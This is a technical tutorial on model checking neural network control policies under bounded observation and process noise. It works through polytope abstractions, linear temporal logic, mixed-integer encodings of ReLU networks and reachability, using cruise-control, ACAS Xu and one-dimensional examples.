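# Model checking neural policies under noise with finite polytope abstractions and linear temporal logic

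## Neural policies in a feedback loop and what it means to verify them

A neural policy is a trained neural network that maps an observation to an action. In a car's cruise control, the observation might be the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, and the action might be to speed up or slow down. Engineers often obtain such a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network to collect more reward. A high reward shows only that the policy did well on the runs that took place. The goal of formal verification is to prove mathematically that the policy, running in a model of its environment, meets a stated requirement on every run the model allows.

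Model checking is the branch of verification that proves properties of a system by exhaustively searching a finite model of it. Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, so a system that involves them must first be reduced to a finite model. One way is to build the model from polytopes, which are bounded sets of points defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Intervals and rectangles are the simplest examples.

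### The loop and its noise

The policy and its environment form a closed loop because each action changes the state of the environment, which changes the next observation. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain the term with cruise control. A closed-loop controller measures the speed and corrects for hills and gusts of wind, while an open-loop controller holds the accelerator in one position regardless of the conditions.

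*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) includes a slightly richer version, adaptive cruise control, among its test problems. A lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives the gap to the lead car and its own car's speed, and outputs an acceleration of plus or minus 1 metre per second squared. The system is unsafe if the gap ever reaches zero. A policy that always brakes would be safe but useless, so the training reward has to favour staying close to the lead car.

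Two kinds of error enter the loop. Observation noise, written d, is the difference between what the policy sees and the true value, such as a distance reading that is 5 centimetres off. Process noise, written w, is a disturbance in how the state moves, such as a gust of wind. Verification assumes known bounds on both but no probabilities. Bacci and colleagues attach probability distributions to the noise when they train a policy, but their proofs use only the sets of possible values. A proof therefore covers the worst sequence of errors within the bounds, however improbable.

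### Why neither test runs nor single outputs settle the matter

Bacci and colleagues capped their cruise-control training episodes at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. With the simplest reward, one point for each step without a crash, they attempted a proof only once a policy averaged the full 1,000 points in tests. That score is decent evidence that the policy avoids crashes for 100 seconds, but slower failures can go undetected. For example, if a policy lets a 20-metre gap shrink by 1 centimetre per second, it loses only one metre in an episode. It passes every test, then crashes after a little more than half an hour of driving.

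Failures can also be too rare for sampling to find. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype compressed its large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. Working backwards from collision states, they usually found a real near-collision (a separation under 500 feet) within a minute of computing. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

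The comparison used random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters, with 100 batches for each of two settings. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average. When they converged from different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no unsafe runs. The simulations also missed unsafe encounters at higher speeds. In the unsafe runs they produced for the different-altitude setting, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second.

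Most earlier work on these networks verified properties of one output at a time, for example that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that such properties cannot establish safety, because they leave out how the aircraft responds to the turn and what the networks advise a few seconds later.

A one-dimensional example shows what goes missing. Let the state be a number x that the policy π has to keep between −1 and 1, and let the next state be

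x' = 1.2x + π(x + d) + w.

Without intervention, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. The policy π(y) = −ReLU(y − 0.5) + ReLU(−y − 0.5), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, outputs 0 while the observation y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and pushes the state back toward 0 outside that range. Starting from x = 0, with perfect observations and a constant disturbance w = 0.01, the state reaches 0.48 after 13 steps and 0.59 after 14. The policy then starts to act, and x settles near 0.64. Under the same disturbance, a policy that always outputs 0 gives identical outputs for the first 14 steps, but then lets x pass 1 at step 17, which is a violation.

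Checking the outputs for all observations would expose the dead policy, but it would not show whether the other one is safe, because safety also depends on the system the network controls. If the growth factor were 2 instead of 1.2, the same network would fail even without noise, since the state would go from x = 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 1.1.

Bacci and colleagues tried analysing the network once, separately from its environment. They computed the ranges of observations for which each action was possible, then used those ranges as switching rules for the environment's dynamics. The method failed on every policy they tested, either running out of time or ending inconclusively. Another approach is to chain copies of the network together, one for each time step, but this quickly becomes impractical. Landers and Doryab note that t calls to a network of n neurons amount to one network with t·n neurons,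 which raises the worst-case work from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. A finite chain also cannot cover every time step of a requirement that must hold forever.

Noise makes verification harder. With exact observations, Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 cruise-control policies safe for all time, with a limit of 300 seconds per policy. When each observation could be off by up to 0.05, they proved only 5 safe. They interpret the drop as a loss of safety. That is probably part of the explanation, but their method can also fail to prove a safe policy safe, so some of the 17 unproved policies may be safe.

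### ReLU networks are affine piece by piece

Many of the methods that follow depend on one structural fact about networks with ReLU neurons. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and replaces every negative result by zero:

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The output layer only multiplies. Call a neuron "on" if its number is positive before the ReLU, and "off" otherwise. Once the on–off pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear is left. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

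π(y) = W₂D(W₁y + b₁),

which is an affine function of the observation y, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The observations that produce this pattern are those for which each entry of W₁y + b₁ has the right sign. That is a finite list of linear inequalities, so the observations form a polytope, provided that y ranges over a bounded set to begin with. A second hidden layer cuts each polytope into smaller ones, again along flat boundaries, because its inputs are affine in y inside the polytope. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions fits the same picture: it picks the action whose output neuron has the highest value, and "this output is at least as large as that one" is one more linear inequality.

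The one-dimensional policy above has two neurons and so four conceivable patterns. One is impossible, since y cannot be above 0.5 and below −0.5 at once. The other three give π(y) = −y − 0.5 for y below −0.5, 0 for y between −0.5 and 0.5, and −y + 0.5 for y above 0.5.

The number of pieces in a network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Landers and Doryab give this growth as the reason exact verification is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The cruise-control networks of Bacci and colleagues have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which allows 2¹²⁸ (roughly 3 × 10³⁸) activation patterns, but nearly all of these are empty because the policy has only two inputs. The first layer's 64 lines divide the input plane into at most 2,081 regions, and the second layer can divide each region into at most 2,081 again, so there are at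 most about 4.3 million pieces. Exact treatment of small controllers is feasible in large part because their observations are low-dimensional.

### Transition systems and temporal logic

A transition system describes behaviour precisely enough to state requirements about it. It consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, a relation that contains the pair (s, s') whenever s' may follow s, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state, such as "the gap is positive". A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation at every step. The relation represents noise by allowing a state to have several successors. For example, if a small sensor error can switch the policy from accelerating to braking, then the state has at least two possible successors, and the relation includes both but not their probabilities.

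Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on runs. It combines the basic facts using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the four time operators relevant here. The thresholds of 5 and 12 metres in the examples are illustrative.

| Operator | Holds at step t when | Cruise-control example |
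|---|---|---|
| always, G p | p holds at step t and every later step | G (gap > 0): the cars never touch |
| eventually, F p | p holds at step t or some later step | F (gap ≤ 12 m): at some point the car closes up |
| next, X p | p holds at step t + 1 | G (gap < 5 m implies X braking): whenever the gap is under 5 metres, the car is braking one step later |
| until, p U q | q holds at some step u ≥ t, and p holds at every step from t up to but excluding u | (speed > 28 m/s) U (gap ≤ 12 m): the car stays faster than the lead car until it has closed up |

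The order of nested operators matters. G F (gap ≤ 12 m) requires the car to come within 12 metres infinitely often, though it may drop back in between, whereas F G (gap ≤ 12 m) requires it to stay within 12 metres from some moment on.

A system satisfies a formula if all its runs satisfy the formula at step 0. A system can therefore satisfy neither a formula nor its negation, when some of its runs satisfy the formula and others do not.

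Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the "until" operator for a small vehicle that has to stay in bounds and more than 5 units away from an obstacle until it is within 8 units of a goal. The formula fails if the vehicle circles forever without arriving. But it places no requirements on the vehicle after arrival, so a vehicle that reaches the goal region and then drives into the obstacle satisfies it. An engineer who wants to exclude that has to add an "always" condition.

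### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens. More precisely, every run that violates a safety requirement has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. For example, once the cars have touched, the run has violated the requirement that they never collide, whatever happens next. With a liveness requirement, every finite beginning can be continued so that the requirement is met. A car that has stayed 30 metres back for an hour might still close the gap.

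A finite test can therefore refute a safety requirement such as "the cars never touch" by producing a crash, but it can never refute a liveness requirement such as "the car eventually closes up". The vehicle requirement of Peper and colleagues combines both kinds, since hitting the obstacle on the way violates safety and never arriving violates liveness. Proving either liveness or safety for all time requires reasoning about infinite runs.

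### Finitely many polytopes in place of infinitely many states

The method covers the infinitely many real states with finitely many polytopes and treats each polytope as one abstract state. It adds a transition from one polytope to another whenever it cannot rule out that some real state in the first moves into the second under noise within the bounds. The resulting finite system is a conservative abstraction, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real closed loop and possibly others. A model checker then examines all runs of this system. If they all satisfy the requirement, and the labels are chosen suitably, then so does every real run, because each real run passes through a sequence of polytopes that the checker has covered. Peper and colleagues conclude that checking the abstraction cannot verify a property that the real system violates. However, a violation in the finite system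 may be spurious, arising only because a polytope groups together states that behave differently.

### Where the method comes from

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) applied temporal logic, until then mainly a subject for philosophers, to software. Pnueli was concerned with programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final output to check. He described a system by its states, transition relation and initial state, and remarked that the description also fits programs that drive robots. He also proved that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula of his logic holds for a system with finitely many states. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, introduced model checking as a practical procedure.

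Model checking did not at first apply to physical systems, because they have infinitely many states. From the 1990s, researchers extended it to hybrid systems, such as thermostats, which combine discrete modes with continuous quantities. Some of this work divided the continuous states into finitely many classes. Manganaris and colleagues describe how researchers then applied such methods to robot controllers without learned parts before turning to neural ones.

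That turn came around 2018. Verisig, an early tool, rewrote a network with smooth (sigmoid) neurons as a hybrid system so that existing software could analyse it together with its environment. Early results for neural controllers covered a limited number of steps. Bacci and colleagues removed this limit for safety requirements in 2021, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), which takes a competing approach, credits them with the first technique to do so. Their method computes polyhedra, which, like polytopes, are described by finitely many linear inequalities but can be unbounded in some directions. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) also uses mixed-integer linear programming, to verify that nonlinear systems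 with ReLU controllers reach a goal and avoid danger.

Finite horizons remain common. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, includes the number of time steps in its definition of a neural feedback system. Peper and colleagues treat LTL requirements on infinite runs, but they describe the real system by a function that gives each state exactly one successor, which excludes noise. Bacci and colleagues include noise but prove only safety. Checking a noisy neural policy against all of LTL requires handling both noise and infinite runs, starting with a model in which one state can have many successors.

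## Combining policy, environment and noise into one transition system

Bacci and colleagues describe the closed loop with three equations:

x' = f(x, a) + c, with c in C

y = g(x) + d, with d in D

a = π(y).

The first equation gives the next state x' from the current state x and the action a, where f is the model of the environment and c is process noise from a fixed set C. In the second equation, g picks out the quantities that the sensors measure, and d is observation noise from a fixed set D. The third equation is the neural policy.

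In the cruise-control problem, the state is the six numbers giving each car's position, speed and acceleration. The function g reduces these to two observed quantities, the gap between the cars (the difference between their positions) and the speed of the controlled car. Each reading can be off by up to ε in either direction, so D is a square with sides of length 2ε. The problem has no process noise, so C contains only zero.

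### One step with many outcomes

Substituting the third and second equations into the first removes the action and the observation:

x' = f(x, π(g(x) + d)) + c.

The state x appears twice on the right because the car moves from its true state, while the noisy reading affects only the choice of action.

Collecting the results for all allowed values of the noise gives a function whose value is a set of states:

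F(x) = { f(x, π(g(x) + d)) + c : c in C, d in D }.

F(x) is the set of successors of the single state x. The transition relation contains the pair (x, x') exactly when x' is in F(x). Together with the initial states and the labels, this relation makes the closed loop a transition system with infinitely many states. The system is nondeterministic, meaning that a run may move from x to any state in F(x), whereas a simulator would pick one by drawing the noise at random.

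If the policy picks from a short list of actions, F(x) consists of one shifted copy of C for each action that some allowed reading would trigger. In the cruise-control problem, F(x) is one or two points. If the policy outputs a continuous quantity, F(x) usually contains infinitely many states, even when C contains only zero.

Removing the action could make requirements that mention it, such as "the car is braking", hard to express. The cruise-control model avoids this problem because its state includes acceleration, so a decision to brake appears as an acceleration of −1 one step later. In a model without such a variable, an engineer can add one that stores the last action.

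When a state can have several successors, saying that it "leads to" a target set is ambiguous. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states that may reach the set, under some noise, from states that must reach it, under all noise. Checking a safety requirement means finding the states that may reach the unsafe set, while checking a liveness requirement means finding those that must reach the goal.

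In the noise-free models of Peper and colleagues, branching arises only from grouping states into cells. With noise, the real system already branches, and grouping adds more branches. A model checker treats both kinds alike, but only the branches from grouping can be spurious.

### The running example

The one-dimensional system x' = 1.2x + π(x + d) + w, with π(y) = −ReLU(y − 0.5) + ReLU(−y − 0.5), fits this scheme. Here g(x) = x, the action is a number, and w corresponds to c. From now on, d and w lie between −0.1 and 0.1, runs start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the requirement is that x always stays between −1 and 1.

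At x = 0.6, the policy receives an observation between 0.5 and 0.7 and outputs a value between 0 and −0.2. Since 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, the successor set F(0.6) is the interval from 0.42 to 0.82. The state may therefore return to the starting interval in one step, but it need not. The same calculation for other states shows that every state between −1 and 1 may return to the starting interval in one step, and that only those between −1/3 and 1/3 must be in it after one step.

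This system is simple enough to solve by hand, which gives a correct answer to compare with the results of the general method. Let δ be the largest possible observation error, with process noise still at most 0.1. The system is symmetric around zero, so it is enough to ask how high x can go. The policy's output never rises as its input rises, so the highest successor of x comes from the lowest possible reading, x − δ, together with w = 0.1. Call this highest successor U(x). For a state x of at least 0.5,

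U(x) = 1.2x + 0.1 if x is at most 0.5 + δ, because the policy sees no reason to act,

U(x) = 0.2x + δ + 0.6 if x is larger.

Starting from 0.5 and taking the worst noise every time, x rises at each step as long as U(x) is greater than x. The first formula always gives a rise. The second does so until x = 0.2x + δ + 0.6, which happens at

x* = 0.75 + 1.25δ.

U is increasing, so no state below x* can jump past it. Every run stays below x*, and the worst run gets arbitrarily close to it. The system is therefore safe exactly when x* is at most 1, which means δ is at most 0.2. With the standard bound of 0.1, x stays between −0.875 and 0.875.

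At δ = 0.3 the limit x* is 1.125, and a violation takes three steps:

| State x | Reading x − 0.3 | Action | Next state, with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 1.088 |

The same derivation with a process noise bound ω in place of 0.1 gives the condition δ + ω ≤ 0.3, so in this system only the sum of the two noise bounds matters.

### What the model takes for granted

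The environment model f has to be known, because a proof about f may not hold for a real system that moves differently. However, some modelling error can be absorbed into the process noise. Suppose the growth factor in the running example is unknown and may vary between 1.15 and 1.25. While x is between −1 and 1, the resulting error is at most 0.05. Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.15 covers this error, and the system is still safe because 0.1 + 0.15 is below 0.3.

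The noise must be bounded, and the bounds must be correct. Bacci and colleagues also assume that C and D are convex polyhedra, so that linear inequalities can describe them in the optimisation that computes successors.

The policy has to be memoryless and deterministic, so that the same observation always produces the same action. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021), a doctoral thesis that presents the same model, states both restrictions explicitly. The first is mostly easy to work around. A policy that averages its last two readings has memory, but it fits the model if the previous reading becomes part of the state, which adds a dimension. Randomised policies are harder to handle. They usually give every action some positive probability, so a model without probabilities would have to allow every action at every step, and hardly anything would be provable.

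### Why the noise carries no probabilities

F depends on C and D but not on how likely the values inside them are. The support of a distribution is the set of values whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Bacci and colleagues require their training distributions to have exactly C and D as supports. Two distributions with the same support therefore give the same transition system.

This helps in practice because bounds are often easier to obtain than distributions. A data sheet may list a distance reading as accurate to within 5 centimetres without giving the error distribution. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) likewise assumes that process and measurement noise come from unknown distributions with known, finite support.

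The noise also need not be independent from one step to the next. The transition relation does not link the choices made at successive steps, so the runs include those produced by a sensor with a constant bias, a wind that blows from one side for an hour, and an adversary who watches the state and picks the worst error each time. The failing run at δ = 0.3 has d = −0.3 and w = 0.1 at every step. Three extreme readings in a row would be rare if the errors were independent and centred on zero, but a badly calibrated sensor and a steady push would produce this run.

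A drawback is that a failure counts however improbable it is. At δ = 0.21 the running example is unsafe, since x* is 1.0125. But the state must get above 0.95 before it can cross 1, and even from x = 1, the two errors must fall short of their extremes by less than 0.01 in total. If the errors were independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, that would happen fewer than 6 times in 10,000, and x would rarely get near 1 in the first place. An engineer might reasonably accept such a system for a short task.

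The objection is much weaker over unlimited time. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with continuous dynamics and independent noise whose support is a known, bounded set. A set of states is robust invariant if no allowed noise can take the system out of it. The paper proves that a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one start if and only if the safe region contains a non-empty robust invariant set. The running example has no such set at δ = 0.21. If it had one, the set's highest state m would be at most 1, and U(m) would also have to belong to the set, which is impossible because U(m) is higher than m. So if the noise is independent and can take any value within its bounds, every run eventually leaves the safe interval with probability 1, although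 it may take a very long time.

The theorem does not make worst-case and probabilistic analysis equivalent. If the safe region contains a robust invariant set but the system starts outside that set, the chance of failure may be anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorem also does not apply directly to the cruise-control policies, because a policy that switches between two actions is not continuous.

### Bounding the probability of failure instead

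In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) object to worst-case analysis because it marks a whole system as unsafe even if the chance of reaching an unsafe state is tiny. They illustrate their probabilistic alternative with a slippery square that has a pit in the middle. An agent tries to move up, down, left or right, and it goes the intended way with probability 70% and each of the other three ways with probability 10%. Worst-case analysis is useless here because some sequence of slips leads to the pit from every start outside the goal.

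Their method divides the square into cells and builds a Markov decision process, a model in which each step consists of a choice followed by a random outcome with known probabilities. The slips stay random. The choice represents what the grouping into cells has hidden, namely which of the actions possible somewhere in the cell the network really takes. For a cell c, the bound on the probability of ending in the pit is

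P(c) = the maximum, over the actions a possible in c, of Σᵢ pᵢ · P(cᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and cᵢ is the worst cell that outcome i can reach from anywhere in c. Cells that touch the pit have P = 1. Repeating the calculation until the numbers settle gives each cell an upper bound on its true probability of failure. The approach requires each action to have finitely many random outcomes.

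Faulty equipment should also be modelled with probabilities. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) considers actuators that fail to carry out an action with a known probability. If the fault were modelled as a nondeterministic choice, it could occur at every step. In the running example, the policy would then be no better than one that always outputs 0, under which a steady disturbance drives the state past 1.

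For randomised policies, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use interval Markov decision processes, which give each transition a range of probabilities. Within one cell, for example, a policy may brake with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Solving the model for the least favourable values gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. In their cruise-control tests, the bound for 7 steps ranged from 0.62, after 29 minutes of computing, to 0.031, after 152 minutes, depending on the shape of the cells and how finely they were split. The horizons they report, from 6 to 20 steps across three problems, were typically the longest they could check in three hours. The worst-case method of Bacci and colleagues produced proofs that hold for all time within five minutes, though for deterministic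 policies and different starting states.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) show in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that bounds from interval models built from reachable sets are not guaranteed to converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. Bounds from set-valued models, which attach each probability to a set of possible successor cells, do converge under the paper's assumptions. A biased sensor would violate one of these assumptions, that the noise is independent and has the same distribution at every step.

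If the distribution is unknown, the ranges can be estimated from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds interval models from sampled trajectories, with guarantees that hold only with some probability. Wu and colleagues first compute a robust invariant set from the noise bounds alone, then use sampled noise only to show that the system probably reaches that set before any failure occurs.

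The worst-case model is better when the bounds are firm, the distribution is doubtful or the errors may be correlated, and the requirement has no time limit. A probabilistic model suits faults that no bound can exclude, randomised policies, and tasks of limited length with an acceptable failure rate, provided the probabilities are defensible. Trying both in turn can also make sense. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) first look for a proof that covers the whole support of the observation noise, and compute probabilities only if they find none. If the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ever is too low to be useful, they compute bounds for a limited number of steps.

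### Noise without bounds

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so its support is the whole real line. In the running example with Gaussian process noise, F(x) would therefore contain every real number, and no policy could pass. This verdict is correct over an infinite run, because from any state between −1 and 1 the next disturbance has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing x outside the interval, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) notes that keeping a noisy system bounded for all time is often impossible, and that researchers therefore commonly state such probabilities over a finite number of steps.

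To use the worst-case model anyway, one has to cut the noise off somewhere. Everett suggests choosing a confidence interval. A proof then covers every run whose noise stays inside the cut, and what remains is to work out how likely that is. A Gaussian draw falls more than four standard deviations from its mean with probability of about 6.3 in 100,000. The cruise-control policy takes two readings per step, so a training episode of 1,000 steps involves 2,000 draws. If they are independent, all of them stay inside with probability

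(1 − 0.000063)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This is a lower bound on the probability of a safe episode, since a reading outside the cut need not cause a crash. If the draws are correlated, multiplying their probabilities is no longer valid, but adding the individual risks is, and this gives a lower bound of 0.87. Both bounds weaken as the episode gets longer. An hour of driving at ten steps per second involves 72,000 draws, and the chance that all of them stay within four standard deviations is about 1%. With a cut at six standard deviations, it is 99.99%.

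A wider cut makes the proof harder, and beyond some width the safety property may no longer hold. Suppose the observation noise in the running example is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.04, while process noise stays within 0.1. The threshold of 0.2 then lies at five standard deviations, and a cut there allows a proof that guarantees 1,000 safe steps with probability 0.9994. A cut at six standard deviations would raise the bound to 0.24, where the system has a violating run. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the widest cut that allows a proof is two standard deviations. About one draw in 22 falls outside that cut, so the guaranteed probability of safety drops below one half after 15 steps.

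## Computing where a polytope of states can go in one step

The function F gives the successors of a single state. The successor set of a polytope P, written F(P), consists of the successors of every state in P.

The set F(P) is often not a polytope, even if P is a rectangle and the environment is linear. A ReLU policy applies a different affine function on each of its pieces, which can bend F(P), and a policy with discrete actions can split it into separate parts. Most methods therefore compute a simpler set that contains F(P), which keeps the abstraction conservative but may add spurious transitions.

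### One maximum per direction

Let δ be a vector that indicates a direction in the state space. (The letter no longer denotes the bound on observation noise, which stays at 0.1 in the running example.) The inner product ⟨δ, x'⟩ measures how far the next state x' lies in that direction. Its largest possible value is

ρ(δ) = maximum of ⟨δ, x'⟩ subject to

x in P, c in C, d in D,

y = g(x) + d, a = π(y), x' = f(x, a) + c.

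Every successor satisfies ⟨δ, x'⟩ ≤ ρ(δ), which describes a half-space whose boundary touches F(P). Bacci and colleagues fix a finite list of directions, called a template, solve one such problem for each, and intersect the half-spaces. The result is the smallest set that contains F(P) and has all its faces perpendicular to template directions. In one dimension, the template {+1, −1} gives an interval. In two dimensions, four directions along the axes give a rectangle, and adding the four diagonals gives an octagon.

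The process noise c does not depend on anything else in the problem, so a program can maximise ⟨δ, c⟩ separately and add the result without losing precision. Observation noise has to stay in the problem because it affects the next state only through the policy.

### The network as linear constraints

The difficult constraint is a = π(y), because a ReLU is not linear. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent it exactly with one extra variable that is either 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes z = ReLU(v), and M is a number larger than any magnitude v can reach. The constraints are

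z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ v + M(1 − s), z ≤ Ms, s = 0 or 1.

If s = 1, the constraints force z = v, so the neuron is on. If s = 0, they force z = 0 and v ≤ 0, so it is off. Bacci and colleagues use the same encoding with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped.

The constant M needs care. If it is too small, the program silently drops real behaviour. With M = 1 and v = 2, for example, no value of s satisfies the constraints, and every state that leads to v = 2 disappears from the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) replaces M with separate bounds l ≤ v ≤ u for each neuron:

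z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ v − l(1 − s), z ≤ us.

These bounds also show which neurons need no 0/1 variable. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on over the region, and one with u ≤ 0 is always off. Only the others, called unstable, can switch.

If the policy picks from a list of actions, the program fixes an action a and requires its output neuron to be at least as high as all the others:

oⱼ ≤ oₐ for every action j.

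When actions tie, each of them satisfies the constraint, which can only add behaviour. If no allowed reading triggers action a, the problem has no solution and the program skips that action. Bacci and colleagues solve a separate set of problems for each action, and for each case of the dynamics if the environment itself switches between behaviours. The cruise-control network has two actions and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so each polytope requires two MILPs per template direction, each with up to 128 binary variables.

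They also keep the resulting polytopes separate. In the cruise-control problem, a single polytope around both outcomes would include cars with an acceleration of 0, which the policy never commands.

### The running example, from 0.5 to 1

Take the cell of states from 0.5 to 1, with d and w between −0.1 and 0.1. The observation y lies between 0.4 and 1.1. The neuron that computes ReLU(−y − 0.5) receives an input between −1.6 and −0.9, so it is always off. The other neuron receives v = y − 0.5, which lies between −0.1 and 0.6, so it is unstable and needs a 0/1 variable. The next state is

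x' = 1.2x − z + w, with z = ReLU(x + d − 0.5).

With only one such variable, it is easy to solve both cases by hand:

| Neuron | Next state | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (x + d ≤ 0.5) | 1.2x + w | 0.82, at x = 0.6, d = −0.1 | 0.5, at x = 0.5 |
| On (x + d ≥ 0.5) | 0.2x − d + w + 0.5 | 0.9, at x = 1, d = −0.1 | 0.4, at x = 0.5, d = 0.1 |

The successor set is therefore the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. Every state in this cell stays within the safe range for at least one more step.

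### Losing the link between state and action

A tempting shortcut is to bound the policy first and the environment afterwards. Over all observations from 0.4 to 1.1, the policy's output lies between −0.6 and 0. The term 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges and the process noise gives

0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1 as the lowest next state,

1.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.3 as the highest.

The interval from −0.1 to 1.3 is almost three times as wide as the true one, and it crosses the safety limit of 1, which is a false alarm. To reach 1.3, the state would have to be 1 while the policy outputs 0, but the policy outputs 0 only for readings of at most 0.5, and at x = 1 the lowest possible reading is 0.9. Bounding the two parts separately ignores that the same x determines both.

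*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) criticizes earlier methods for applying the policy's extreme outputs at every state. Smaller cells reduce the error but do not remove it. For a cell from 1 − h to 1, with h at most 0.4, separate bounds give a highest successor of 0.9 + h instead of 0.9, so the error equals the cell's width.

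The same loss occurs if a program computes one polytope for the uncontrolled motion and another for the effect of the actions, then adds them. The result is their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other, and it includes pairs that never occur together. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, avoid this by rewriting the policy and its linear environment as a single ReLU network. Since

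x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

extra neurons can carry the state unchanged through every layer, and the last layer combines it with the action. Tools built to analyse ordinary networks can then treat state and action jointly.

### Boxes and other templates

Even with exact maxima, the enclosing polytope can be much larger than F(P) if its faces point in the wrong directions. Entesari and Fazlyab call this shape mismatch and distinguish it from propagation error, which comes from imprecise maxima. Shape mismatch cannot occur here in one dimension, because the successor set is itself an interval, but it can be severe in two.

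Suppose the controlled car is between 0 and 25 metres along the road, and the lead car is exactly 20 metres ahead of it. The tightest box allows positions from 0 to 25 for the controlled car and from 20 to 45 for the lead car. It therefore includes the state with the controlled car at 25 and the lead car at 20, which is a crash. We can rule this state out by adding a direction to the template for the controlled car's position minus the lead car's. The maximum in that direction is −20, so the gap is at least 20 metres everywhere in the polytope.

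Bacci and colleagues observed this on a trained policy. Boxes produced a false crash, and octagons avoided it because they bound the difference between the two positions. The researchers' custom template also bounds this difference but leaves the absolute positions unbounded, which matters for proofs over unlimited time.

Using more directions takes more computation. In n dimensions, a box requires solving 2n maximization problems and an octagon 2n², so a six-dimensional state requires 12 or 72 for each action. A few well-chosen directions can work better than a long standard list, but they have to be chosen, which Bacci and colleagues do by hand for each environment.

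Entesari and Fazlyab automate the choice of face directions. If a polytope is given by Hx ≤ h and an affine layer y = Wx + b has an invertible matrix W, the rows of HW⁻¹ give the directions of the image's faces. When W is not invertible, they use its pseudoinverse as a heuristic. Poorly chosen directions make the polytope larger, but it remains valid because a maximisation still sets the position of each face.

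Finally, the finite system needs a list of the cells that the enclosing set touches. Peper and colleagues first discard cells that don't touch a bounding box, then test the rest against a tighter polytope. The second test removes some spurious transitions, but building the abstraction took 7 to 18 times as long as with boxes alone.

### Enumerating the affine pieces

For a ReLU policy in a linear or piecewise linear environment, F(P) can be computed exactly. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, process the network layer by layer. For each of the 2ⁿ on–off patterns of a layer with n neurons, they find the polytope of inputs that produce the pattern and apply the corresponding affine function. The layer's output is a union of polytopes, and each one is passed to the next layer. To stay exact in the closed loop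 and avoid reintroducing the dependency loss, a program must keep each output polytope with the polytope of states that produced it.

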